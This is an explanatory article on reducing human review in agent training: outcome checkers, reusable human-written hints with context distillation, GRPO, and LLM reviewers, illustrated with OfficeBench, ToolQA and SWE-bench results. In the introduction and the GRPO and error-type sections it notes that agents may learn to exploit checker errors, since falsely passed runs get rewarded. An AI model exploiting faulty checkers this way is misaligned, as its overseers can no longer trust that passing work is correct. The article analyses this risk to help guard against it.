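# Reducing human review effort in agent training: failed runs, reusable hints and LLM reviewers

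## How agents are trained and where human review time goes

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using software tools or a computer. Developers improve agents by training them on records of earlier attempts. Much of the human work in this training is review, in which someone reads the record of an attempt, finds what went wrong and says what the agent should have done. The reading is slow because the records are long.

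Developers can reduce human review work in three ways. They can have people read only the failed attempts. They can write one short instruction, called a hint, for each kind of mistake and reuse it wherever that mistake recurs. Or they can have another language model review the attempts. All three methods shift some judgement from people to software. The main danger is that the software's errors go unnoticed or that the agent learns to exploit them.

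### A short task from start to finish

*OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 300 office tasks with simulated email, calendars and documents. In one of the simplest, the agent must add a meeting to Bob's calendar from 10:30 to 11:00 a.m. on 17 May 2024.

The agent works in a loop. It writes a thought about what to do next, issues an action such as opening an application, and receives an observation, which is whatever the software returns. The model then takes the task and everything that has happened so far as its input and goes round again. The pattern comes from *ReAct* (2022), a method of prompting language models to mix reasoning with action. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. The full record of one attempt, in order, is a run, or trajectory. Here is a run for Bob's meeting:

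| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This needs the calendar. | Switch to the calendar application | Switched to calendar |
| 2 | The event belongs to Bob, 10:30 to 11:00 on 17 May. | Create the event "Meeting" for Bob with those times | Event created |
| 3 | Nothing else to do. | Finish the task | Run ends |

The actions and observations come from an OfficeBench agent. It logged no thoughts, so the ones shown here are examples of what a ReAct agent writes.

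For this task, a program called an outcome checker can decide whether the run succeeded. It compares the run's final answer or end state with a known correct one. The checker for Bob's meeting searches his calendar file for the right start time, the right end time and the word "meeting", and checks nothing else about the event. If the task is to change one score in a spreadsheet, the checker looks for the exact new value in that cell. If the task is to find a time when Alice and Bob are both free, many answers are right, so the checker runs a short script to confirm that both calendars contain the event and that neither has a clash. OfficeBench also counts a run as failed if the agent repeats the same action five times in a row or reaches 50 steps.

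People have to write these checks for each task, and they get some wrong. Before training an agent on OfficeBench, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025, *Memento No More*) reviewed its tasks and found incorrect pass conditions, faulty files and task descriptions that did not match the expected answers. They repaired what they could and dropped 14 of the 300 tasks.

### Three ways to train on runs

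The most direct method is imitation. Developers collect successful runs from people, a stronger model or the agent itself, and train the model to reproduce the actions in them. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* that an expert's runs contain only the situations an expert gets into. An agent that opens the wrong file at step 3 is in a situation its training never covered, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the number of steps.

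Correction starts instead from the agent's own runs, mistakes included. An expert supplies the action the agent should have taken at the points it reached. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the classical algorithm, the expert labels every situation the agent visits, and the error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant in which the expert, another language model, takes over at a random turn and finishes the task. In the method of Alakuijala and colleagues, a person writes only a hint. The agent's own model produces the corrected action with the hint in its prompt, and a procedure called context distillation then trains the model to act that way without the hint.

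In reinforcement learning (RL) nobody says what the agent should have done. The agent makes an attempt, a checker or a grader gives it a reward, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training makes the actions in high-reward runs more likely. The usual form for agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is fast becoming the standard for training them. Older methods trained a second model to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average as the yardstick:

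advantage of a run = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the agent tries Bob's task eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing run gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing run about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the passing runs more likely and those in the failing runs less likely. With pass/fail rewards, this is closely related to imitation. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) splits the calculation into two parts and shows that one has the same form as imitation, with the agent's own successes in place of an expert's. The other part pushes the model away from its failures.

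If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every run's reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task. For this reason, Li and colleagues trained their GRPO agents on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty from a collection of more than 2,000. The calculation also doesn't account for how a run earned its reward. If seven attempts fail and the checker wrongly passes the eighth, that run gets an advantage of about +2.65, so training reinforces it more strongly than either of the two passing runs in the example above. Every step in a run gets the same advantage, so training doesn't treat a single bad step among fifty differently from the rest.

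Li and colleagues compared the methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to repair. An 8-billion-parameter model trained by correction repaired 29.8% of them. The alternatives they tried, including imitation and GRPO, scored at least 3.6 percentage points lower. The models were small and the GRPO runs used a fraction of the tasks, so the ranking may not hold for larger agents. Developers often combine methods. The research agent in *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) was trained first by imitation and then by GRPO, with language models supplying the reward. A fast, cheap model graded every attempt and passed doubtful cases to a second model.

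### What reviewers spend their time on

The human reviewer decides whether the run succeeded, finds the step that went wrong, says what the agent should have done there, and checks that the correction works. Suppose the agent had entered Bob's meeting as ending at 11:30. The reviewer sees that the event is wrong, traces the error to step 2, and writes a hint. One of the hints that Alakuijala and colleagues wrote for OfficeBench would fit here, instructing the agent to use the exact times in the task and not to make up its own. The reviewer then has the agent repeat the step with the hint in its prompt and checks the result.

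Of these four parts, imitation and RL mainly need the verdict on each run, though RL needs a very large number of verdicts. Correction needs all four, so it takes the most human attention per run.

Alakuijala and colleagues estimated that each finished hint took 19 minutes of human time. Annotators spent 5 minutes reading a failed run to identify the mistake, and another 5 writing the hint and a prompt that lets a language model find the same mistake in other runs. They spent the remaining 9 minutes checking that the prompt flagged the right steps and that the hint fixed them. Deciding whether runs had succeeded took no human time because the outcome checkers did it. The annotators were the paper's authors and already knew the tasks, so newcomers would probably need longer.

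Longer runs and more detailed labels take much more human time. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, reports that annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task and more than 5,000 person-hours on all 305 tasks. Runs averaged 55 steps, each with a screenshot. Annotators gave every step four labels: which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it.

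The annotators' guidelines give a small example in which the agent must add a slide titled "Closing remarks" to a presentation and save the file under a new name. When the agent clicks the New Slide button, the annotator records the subgoal "create a slide at the end". The annotator marks it feasible if the application and the file allow it, and complete only if that click fully creates the slide. A second person labelled each run without seeing the annotator's labels and then compared the two sets. If the labels differed on more than 5% of the steps, the task went back for rework.

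The 5,000 hours average about 18 minutes a step. These labels are for a benchmark, and a developer who only wants to find the first serious mistake in a run can spend much less time. Still, the figure gives an idea of how long it takes people to read long runs carefully in 2026.

The labour-saving measures cut different parts of this work. If people read only the failed runs, an outcome checker judges success for them, and they don't have to read the runs that passed. This depends on tasks with known answers. Without those, Alakuijala and colleagues suggest looking for runs that never finish and for errors in the agent's code, and having people label the rest by hand.

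Reusing hints means people don't have to explain repeatedly what the agent should have done. A person writes one hint for each kind of mistake, and software inserts it wherever that mistake occurs. Developers find those places with a mistake filter, a script or prompted language model that searches many runs for one kind of mistake.

An LLM reviewer, which researchers also call a judge or verifier, is a language model that reads a run and gives a verdict on it. It takes over the search for the faulty step and, where no outcome checker exists, can also decide whether the run succeeded. None of the measures removes the need for the final check, and a mistake filter must itself be checked to see whether it works.

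### Four kinds of error

Software that makes a judgement in place of a person can err in two ways, and the consequences depend on the judgement. An outcome checker or LLM reviewer that decides whether a run succeeded can accept a bad run or reject a good one. A mistake filter can flag a nonexistent mistake or miss a real one.

| Term | Meaning | In Bob's calendar |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | A judge of success accepts a run that failed | The meeting is in place, but the agent also deleted Bob's lunch; the checker only searches for the meeting |
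| False fail | A judge of success rejects a run that succeeded | The agent named the event "Appointment"; the checker requires the word "meeting" |
| False alarm | A mistake filter flags a mistake that is not there | A filter for invented times flags a run that copied the times correctly |
| Missed mistake | A mistake filter overlooks a mistake that is there | The same filter lets through a run in which the agent guessed the end time |

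Researchers use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. Alakuijala and colleagues apply it to mistake filters, where a positive means "this run contains the mistake". A false positive is then a false alarm, and the harm is an unneeded hint. For a judge of success, a positive means "this run succeeded", so a false positive is a failed run that the judge passes, and in RL the agent gets a reward for failing. A low false-positive rate for a mistake filter therefore does not show how often a judge of success passes failed runs.

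### Positions and disputed questions

People disagree about how much of the review to automate. Alakuijala and colleagues represent the view that people should keep writing the corrections, but write only a few and reuse them. Others would hand the whole review to language models, including the corrections. A more cautious group accepts machine help with the reading but wants any automated verdict tested against human judgement. The dispute depends on five questions: whether the failed runs are the ones that need reading, whether a hint written for one mistake helps elsewhere, how closely LLM reviewers agree with people, what an agent learns from a reviewer that makes mistakes, and how much human checking such a reviewer still needs. On agreement with people, the best LLM reviewer that Wang and colleagues tested on OSWorld-Pro came close to human labels on completed subgoals but fell well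 short on feasibility.

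## The case for a few reusable hints written by people

One way to reduce review effort is to have people write the corrections and software apply each one wherever it is relevant. *Memento No More* makes the most fully developed case for this approach. Alakuijala and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

They argue for human correction partly because a model that criticises its own work can only fix the mistakes it notices. They cite research from 2023 in which language models were bad at this, though models have changed a great deal since then. They also argue that hints take people less work. Training an agent by imitation may require people to write whole runs, and reinforcement learning from human ratings requires many more judgements. A hint is a sentence or two, and it can correct the same mistake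 in many runs.

### Writing the first hints

Alakuijala and colleagues trained one agent for OfficeBench and another for ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by searching databases and documents. They used 1,076 ToolQA questions on six subjects, including flights, Airbnb listings and the DBLP network of academic papers. The questions follow 100 templates, such as "Which [business category] has the highest review count in [city], [state]?". Both agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and acted by writing short Python programs.

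Before any training, a person watches the agent attempt the training tasks using only descriptions of its tools. The person notes common mistakes and adds guidance to the prompt, such as examples of tool use or a strategy for one type of question. All tasks of the same type share the same guidance. Adding this guidance to the tool descriptions raised the untrained model's success rate from 66.1% to 96.9% on ToolQA test tasks and from 17.2% to 89.1% on OfficeBench test tasks.

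Those scores depend on someone choosing the right hints for each task. An agent that must handle any task needs all the hints in its prompt, and with that long prompt the scores fell to 88.4% and 81.3%. The paper calls this the Memento effect, because the agent resembles a person who cannot form new memories and relies on a growing pile of notes. The proposed remedy is to train the hints into the model so that it no longer needs them in its prompt.

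### Context distillation

The training method is older than its use in agents. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it to reproduce the effect of a prompt without including the prompt, which takes up some of the model's limited context and adds computation every time the model runs. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the prompt in that experiment contained fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved well. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the method to task instructions and step-by-step reasoning.

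Ordinary distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In context distillation the student and the teacher start as the same model and differ only in what they see. The teacher has the hint in its prompt and the student does not. Training adjusts the student until

π_new(a | s) ≈ π_old(a | s, h)

Here s is the task and everything so far in the run, a is the next action, including the thought before it, h is the hint, and π is the probabilities that a model gives to its possible actions. The formula means that the new model without the hint should be about as likely to take each action as the old model was with the hint.

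To measure how far apart the two models are, Alakuijala and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each token, the divergence is

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the agent is about to write code that collects names, and it can use a list, which keeps duplicates, or a set, which removes them. The teacher has seen a hint about duplicates and gives "set" a probability of 0.9 and "list" 0.1. The student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence drops to about 0.04.

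The student learns from all the teacher's probabilities, which hold more information than the one action the teacher took. In a simpler version, the student copied the teacher's chosen tokens from successful runs only. After three rounds, it reached 96.7% on ToolQA, against 97.9% for the full method. Because the simpler version changed both what the student learned from each run and which runs it used, the experiment does not show how much of the small gap comes from the probabilities.

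In the first round, the teacher attempts every ToolQA training task three times with the relevant initial hints, and the student trains on the resulting steps. Training removes each section of the hints from the student's prompt with a probability of 0.9, so on average one section in ten remains. The stated reason for keeping some is that a student that never saw any guidance might stop paying attention to its prompt. The random removal also varies the training examples. On ToolQA, the student scored 91.8% after the first round with a removal rate of 0.9, 91.3% with all hints removed, and 86.4% with a rate of 0.5. The first two scores are too close to tell apart. On OfficeBench, the corresponding scores were 82.8%, 79.4% and 77.2%, with more noise.

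### Correcting the mistakes that remain

After the first round, the agent works without hints and still makes mistakes that nobody foresaw. The second and third rounds correct them as follows.

1. The agent attempts the training tasks again, with no hints in its prompt.
2. The outcome checker picks out the failed runs, and a person reads some of them to see which kinds of mistake recur.
3. For each kind of mistake, the person writes a mistake filter and a hint.
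4. The filters search the runs and flag the steps where each mistake occurs.
5. At each flagged step, software adds the matching hint to the end of the prompt, and the model writes new actions with the hint in view.
6. Context distillation trains the model to take the new actions without the hint.

One example is a question about which institutions took part in a study called "2D-FRFT Encryption". The agent looks up the paper in DBLP, collects each author's institution in a list and submits it. An institution with two authors on the paper appears twice, so the answer is wrong. The corrective hint reads "Remember to remove duplicate institutions." With this hint in its prompt, the same model collects the institutions in a set, so each appears only once. The student then trains on the corrected step, with the question and the earlier steps in its prompt but not the hint.

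Some filters need an LLM reviewer, as a hypothetical mistake with citation counts shows. The DBLP tool for looking up two co-authors returns the number of papers they wrote together, the titles, and a list of each paper's citation count. In the tool's documentation, the example pair has one joint paper with 95 citations. An agent asked for their total citations could easily count the entries in the list and answer 1. A script would have trouble catching this, because the same line of code is correct when the question asks for the number of papers. An LLM reviewer can read the question together with the code. Once it has flagged the step, a hint to add up the numbers in the list would repair this run and any other run with the same mistake.

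The hint appears only at the flagged step. Earlier steps in the run stay unchanged, so the model learns what to do in a situation its own behaviour led to. Because few steps are flagged, the method samples several corrected actions at each. In the second round, 99 flagged steps on ToolQA yielded 208 corrected actions.

Training only on corrected steps could damage what the agent already does well, since they come mostly from tasks it finds hard. The authors therefore balance the data by adding whole runs of the agent with its initial hints, both from task types with few corrected steps and from tasks it already handles. In the second round on OfficeBench, only 178 of the 651 training examples were corrected steps. Without balancing, the final success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower on ToolQA and 1.5 points lower on OfficeBench. The ToolQA difference is well outside the noise between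 repeated trials, but the OfficeBench difference is about the same size as the noise.

### The relation to DAgger

Alakuijala and colleagues describe their algorithm as related to DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced. In each iteration, DAgger adds the expert's new labels to all the earlier ones and trains the learner on the combined dataset. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the expert has to judge each of the learner's actions and supply a better one where it disagrees.

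Doing that at every step would take a person a very long time. In the first round on ToolQA, three attempts at each training task came to 7,107 steps. Researchers had looked for ways to ask the expert less often long before language-model agents. In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) consulted the expert only when several versions of the learner disagreed, which they took as a sign that the situation was unfamiliar. On a car-racing game and a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as DAgger and required fewer questions to the expert.

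The hint method instead saves labour by using the agent's own model, with a hint in its prompt, as the expert. A person writes one hint for each kind of mistake, and the model works out the answer for each step. The hinted model is a weaker expert because it may misapply the hint and labels only the steps that a filter flags. DAgger's mathematical guarantee applies to an expert who labels every situation the learner visits. The hint method also trains each round on newly collected data, whereas DAgger keeps all the data from earlier iterations. The balancing step partly serves the purpose of that older data.

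### Results by round

The success rates below are for test tasks the agents had not trained on. Each is an average of three trials, except GPT-4o's, which comes from one trial.

| Agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, all tool descriptions in the prompt | 61.0% | 14.6% |
| Untrained Llama, all hints in the prompt | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all hints in the prompt | 87.5% | 86.9% |
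| GPT-4o, all hints in the prompt | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Trained Llama after round 1, no hints | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained Llama after round 2, no hints | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Trained Llama after round 3, no hints | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The comparison with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 is dated, since both models are from 2024. Even against them, the trained agent led by only 0.4 percentage points on OfficeBench, which is less than one task in a test set of fewer than 90. Its lead on ToolQA was more convincing. It was also cheaper to run, because its prompts on ToolQA were about 7% as long as those of the untrained Llama with all the hints. Its scores on standard programming and mathematics tests hardly changed.

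The trained agent's improvement between rounds is better evidence for corrective hints than its lead over other models. From the first round to the third, success rose by 7.5 percentage points on OfficeBench and 6.1 on ToolQA, where the failure rate fell from 8.2% to 2.1%. The final agents also did slightly better than the untrained model did with hints chosen for each task. But the initial hints raised success far more than the corrective ones, especially on OfficeBench, where the untrained model could do very little with tool descriptions alone.

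ToolQA required 32 corrective hints and OfficeBench required 24. (The May 2025 preprint reports 36 for ToolQA.) Dividing the number of flagged steps by the number of hints gives a rough idea of how often each hint was used.

| Benchmark and round | Corrective hints | Flagged steps | Steps per hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQA, round 2 | 14 | 99 | 7.1 |
| ToolQA, round 3 | 18 | 68 | 3.8 |
| OfficeBench, round 2 | 12 | 66 | 5.5 |
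| OfficeBench, round 3 | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |

Each hint improved results about half as much in the third round as in the second. We would expect this if people deal with the common mistakes first, leaving rarer and more varied ones. Hints take just as long to write in later rounds, so each further improvement takes more human time.

### How accurate the filters were

The method depends on the filters finding the right steps. Alakuijala and colleagues report that the filters' average false-alarm and missed-mistake rates were mostly below 1%.

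Those rates are less informative than they look because each kind of mistake is rare. If a filter checks 1,000 steps and seven contain the mistake, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means it also flags about five sound steps. Even if it catches all seven mistakes, about five of its twelve flags are wrong. The missed-mistake rates are harder to interpret. One of them is 0.1%, which is probably a share of all the steps checked rather than of the real mistakes. The largest round had only about a hundred flagged steps, so missing a single real mistake would give a rate of about 1%. If so, the filters could have missed more than 0.1% of the real mistakes.

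False alarms and missed mistakes do little harm here. A false alarm gives the model a reminder it didn't need, and the model will often take the same action as before. A missed mistake leaves one example out of the training data, but the agent can still learn from other steps with the same mistake. People also checked each filter's flags before using them, and the success rates in the table already include the effect of any remaining errors.

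### How much human time it took

The authors estimate that each hint took 19 minutes, which comes to 10.1 hours for the 32 ToolQA hints and 7.6 hours for the 24 OfficeBench hints. One appendix to the paper gives these totals, but another gives about 8 hours for ToolQA and 10 for OfficeBench, apparently with the two numbers swapped.

These totals leave out the initial hints. Alakuijala and colleagues regard writing those as ordinary prompt engineering, which any application of a language model needs. That is reasonable when comparing training methods, but a developer who wants to know the total human effort behind such an agent should include it, particularly since the initial hints produced most of the improvement.

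A rough calculation shows where the saving comes from. ToolQA had about 646 training tasks, so three attempts at each make about 1,940 runs. Reading a run takes about 5 minutes. The calculation assumes that the agent fails on 8.2% of the training runs, its failure rate on the test tasks after the first round. For OfficeBench, the same reasoning gives about 575 runs and a failure rate of 17.2%.

| Human work in the second round | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
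|---|---|---|
| Read every run | 161 hours | 48 hours |
| Read every failed run | 13 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Write and check one hint per kind of mistake | 4.4 hours | 3.8 hours |

The first two rows cover only reading, while the last also includes writing the hints and filters and checking that they work, so the table understates what the hints save. But the 19 minutes allow for reading only one failed run per hint, which overstates the savings because a person would usually have to read several before noticing that a mistake recurs.

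The outcome checker saves by far the most time, cutting the reading on ToolQA to about a twelfth. Hints then cut the remaining time to about a third on ToolQA and half on OfficeBench. The checker saves less when the agent fails more often. If the agent failed half the time, reading every failed run on ToolQA would take 81 hours. Reusable hints would then save much more time, as long as the additional failures were of the same few kinds.

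At the other extreme, each hint in the third round on OfficeBench corrected only 2.5 steps. Reading and correcting those steps separately would have taken a person 25 minutes, at 5 minutes to read and 5 to write for each step, compared with 19 minutes using the hint. If mistakes were any rarer, writing a filter would hardly be worth the effort.

### When the method should work

The low labour figures depend on known answers. Without those answers, people have to do much of the sorting themselves, and most of the saving calculated above disappears. Even with known answers, nobody reads a flawed run that passes the checker.

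For hints to be reusable, mistakes also have to recur. ToolQA makes this likely, because its 1,076 questions come from only 100 templates and each template appears in both the training and the test tasks. Every OfficeBench task is different, and the hints were used less there, but they still helped. The authors separately tested how far hints carry over to new kinds of question by holding back some of the templates. They expect the method to work best when tasks share tools, and when developers know which tools a training task does not need, so that they can keep the teacher's prompt short.

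Alakuijala and colleagues are AI researchers who wrote the hints themselves, and they think a typical machine-learning engineer could do the same. That is plausible for writing prompts, but less clear for tasks in accounting or medicine, where the person has to know the subject to see that a step is wrong. In those fields, an engineer and a specialist might both have to look at each failed run.

The same model serves as the reviewer that finds mistakes and the teacher that corrects them. This keeps costs down, and developers do not need a stronger model. However, the model must be able to recognise a mistake once someone has described it, and to act correctly once someone has reminded it. A hint about duplicates works because Llama can already remove them. If the model cannot do a task even with good instructions, the teacher cannot provide a correct action for the student to learn.

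### Later experiments on training advice into a model

Later research supports parts of this design and raises doubts about others. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained small web-research agents on advice drawn from the agents' own earlier runs. A language model wrote the advice, so the experiment tests the training method and not the value of having people write the advice.

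It gives good support for inserting advice only where it applies. On one set of web questions, agents whose teacher received advice chosen for each step scored 31.2%, while those whose teacher had the same advice throughout the run scored 23.2%. After three iterations, the agents trained with constant advice answered without using any tool in 64% of cases, which the agents trained with step-by-step advice never did. Chen and colleagues think that advice about finishing a task reached the constant-advice teacher too early and taught the agent to stop before it had searched. General principles also held up better over several iterations than advice full of details from particular runs. The hint about duplicate institutions is closer to a general principle, since it names no paper or author.

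The experiment gives less support to correcting steps in the agent's own runs. The usual reason for such corrections, also given in *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), is that imitation leaves a student unprepared for its own mistakes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students entirely on their own output, using reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student for actions to which the teacher assigns low probability. These students outperformed the alternatives in mathematics, text games and specialised tasks, and kept more of their other abilities.

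Chen and colleagues also found strong gains from this kind of training in the first iteration, but the gains did not last. After one update, the student took an average of 21.9 turns per run, compared with 4.5 for its teacher. When a run has gone badly wrong, correcting the next step may not show the agent how to do the whole task well. Training on complete, successful runs by the teacher was more stable.

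*Memento No More* combines the two approaches. Its corrections apply to the agent's own steps, and its balancing procedure adds complete runs that the agent made with its initial hints. This may be why performance kept rising over three rounds. The experiments ended there, so they do not show whether performance would keep rising over many more.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tested in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026) whether an agent should also learn the explanation of its mistake. In the hint method, the student never sees the hint and learns only from what the teacher does with it. Zeng and colleagues instead left the wrong action in the student's context, added a message saying it was wrong, and trained the student to write a critique of the mistake followed by the right action. Across four models and two sets of tasks, this beat training on the corrected action alone by an average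 of 8.4 percentage points. Training on the critique alone also beat training on the corrected action alone. Developers who use hints may therefore be giving up some performance when they leave the explanation out of what the student learns.

In that experiment, a language model wrote all the critiques with access to information that the student lacked, including the reference actions and the criteria for success. When Zeng and colleagues took this information away, the trained agents' success rates fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Detailed instructions on what to look for mattered less. This suggests that a good correction depends heavily on knowing what the task requires. The annotators in *Memento No More* knew this because they had studied the tasks. But if a benchmark already has reference answers, developers can give them to a model instead. Alakuijala and colleagues themselves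 propose giving LLM reviewers more autonomy in future work.

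## The case for handing the review to language models

Other researchers have language models diagnose the failures and write the corrections, and some also let a model decide whether the run succeeded.

The main reason to use language models for the review is cost. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes manual annotation as prohibitively expensive for tasks like its own, in which an agent repairs software over nearly 100 turns. Models are also much faster. In *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), language models processed 3,000 failed runs on websites in about 26 minutes, for $2.98. People would need 250 hours just to read that many runs at the five minutes per run they took in *Memento No More*.

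Reinforcement learning widens the gap because it needs many verdicts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a web agent with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A typical training run made 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost about $545 in total, or just over a cent each. At five minutes a verdict, a person working full time would need almost two years to judge as many. Judging may also have to continue because websites change. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, found that an agent for shopping on live websites got gradually worse within about a week after they stopped training it.

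A model can also read runs that nobody would otherwise look at. Developers who train by imitation usually discard failed runs. In SWE-smith, a public collection of about 25,000 software-repair runs, 61% of the runs failed. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) read 20 of these failed runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes, so most of the work in those runs was sound.

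In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) add an argument based on the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that AI methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. If that holds here, human review limits what an agent can learn, and developers should phase it out even where they can afford it.

### Hints that a model writes

*Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei, 2025) describes the pipeline closest to that of *Memento No More*. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store of text, in this case hints, for useful passages and adds them to a model's prompt. The agents did household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and bought products in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

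1. The agent attempts 1,200 training tasks, and the benchmark's own checks separate the successes from the failures.
2. GPT-4o reads each failed run and writes one to four hints of at most 120 characters. It must use placeholders instead of particular names, as in "Ensure the {container} is open before attempting to place the {object} inside."
3. Software removes near-duplicates and files each hint under a type of chore or product.
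4. The agent attempts tasks again. At the start of each run, a small model picks three hints of the right type and software adds them to the prompt.
5. A student model trains on the successful runs from step 4, with the hints deleted.

The student that learned from hinted runs is fairly compared with one that trained on the agent's successful runs from step 1, which involved no hints. With a 14-billion-parameter model, training without hints raised success on ALFWorld test tasks from 79.9% to 85.5%, while the student that learned from hinted runs reached 91.0%. The difference between the two students is 15 of 268 test runs, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On WebShop the hints made almost no difference, with 43.5% success against 43.0%.

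GPT-4o wrote between 650 and 831 hints for each agent on each benchmark, not counting duplicates, compared with the 24 to 32 that Alakuijala and colleagues wrote. No person checks them. The pipeline can tolerate some bad hints because it drops failed runs, so a hint that misleads the agent usually leaves nothing in the training data. Bad hints do more damage when they stay in the prompt. On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 13.0% of the time without hints and 8.5% with them. Ibrahim and colleagues think the hints pushed the small model towards the wrong product attributes.

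Hindsight Hint Distillation gives the hint writer more information. Software first compresses the failed run by keeping the agent's actions and cutting long observations to snippets. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the compressed run with the task description and the known correct patch, the code change that fixed the fault. It writes a hint of no more than three sentences that must not mention the patch. The agent retries the task with this hint added to the description. It then trains on its successful runs, both with and without hints, and the cycle repeats for three rounds. The agent gets no hints in the final test.

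One published hint shows why the known answer is useful. A user of pandas, a data-analysis library, had asked for a new argument called "suffixes". The developers who made the change called it "result_names", and the hint was to use that name, which the agent could not have worked out from the request. DeepSeek-V3 is instructed to suggest improvements to the task description, so some hints clarify the task rather than correct a mistake by the agent. The clarified tasks still give the agent more successful runs to learn from.

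Wang and colleagues compared the method with several others on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives first-attempt success rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 43.0% | 35.2% |
| Agent's own successful runs only | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Expert's plan inserted mid-run | 45.6% | 38.6% |
| Short hint inserted mid-run | 47.2% | 41.0% |
| Short hint at the start | 51.2% | 42.0% |

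In the third row, DeepSeek-V3 takes over partway through a run and, knowing the answer, writes a plan for how to continue. These plans led to slightly more successful retries than the short hints did, but the agent learned less from them. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the agent would not have produced the plan itself, so training on it encourages the agent to memorise the expert's reasoning. When the hint comes at the start, the agent writes every step itself. An early hint can also stop it from going down a wrong path.

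The last three rows roughly separate the effect of brevity from that of timing. For Qwen, replacing the plan with a short hint added 1.6 percentage points, and moving the hint to the start added 4.0. For GLM, the gains were 2.4 and 1.0. Short, early hints worked best for both models, but the experiment doesn't show whether brevity or timing matters more.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result, which favoured choosing advice for each step. The content of the advice may explain the difference. Some of their general lessons applied only near the end of a task, whereas a hint from Hindsight Hint Distillation clarifies a single task, so it is relevant from the first step.

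### Making use of failed runs without correcting them

Ding changes the task to match what the agent did. Suppose the agent sets Bob's meeting to end at 11:30 instead of 11:00. If the task had asked for a meeting ending at 11:30, the same run would be a correct example. The idea comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a reinforcement-learning method that treats the goal an agent reached as the goal it was meant to reach.

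AgentHER first sorts failed runs by type and discards those with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth keeping. It then lists what each remaining run achieved, using only facts from the observations. GPT-4o-mini writes a new task that the run would satisfy and rates its confidence in the match. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, then checks whether the run satisfies the new task. If either model's confidence is too low, GPT-4o-mini tries again, up to a total of three attempts. If no attempt passes both models, the published algorithm can still keep a new task that GPT-4o-mini rated slightly below the confidence threshold and that Qwen2.5-72B never checked.

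The experiment used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, with 200 tasks held back for testing. GPT-3.5 supplied 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the successes alone completed 17.8% of the test tasks. Adding the relabelled failures raised this to 26.5%. The strongest rival method, which extracts reusable workflows from successful runs, reached 22.4%. Relabelling was necessary for the gain, since a model trained on the same failures under their original tasks completed only 13.9%.

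Three annotators with doctoral training in language processing judged a sample of the new tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, 5.9% of the accepted tasks did not match their runs (about 10 of 169). With a second judge, 2.9% did not match (about 4 of 137). The second judge probably helps, but the sample is too small to show that it halves the error rate. Adding the second judge raised the cost from $1.78 to $2.98 and the trained agent's success rate by 0.8 percentage points. The annotators also found that 39% of the rejected tasks they sampled were valid, so the filters discard many usable tasks.

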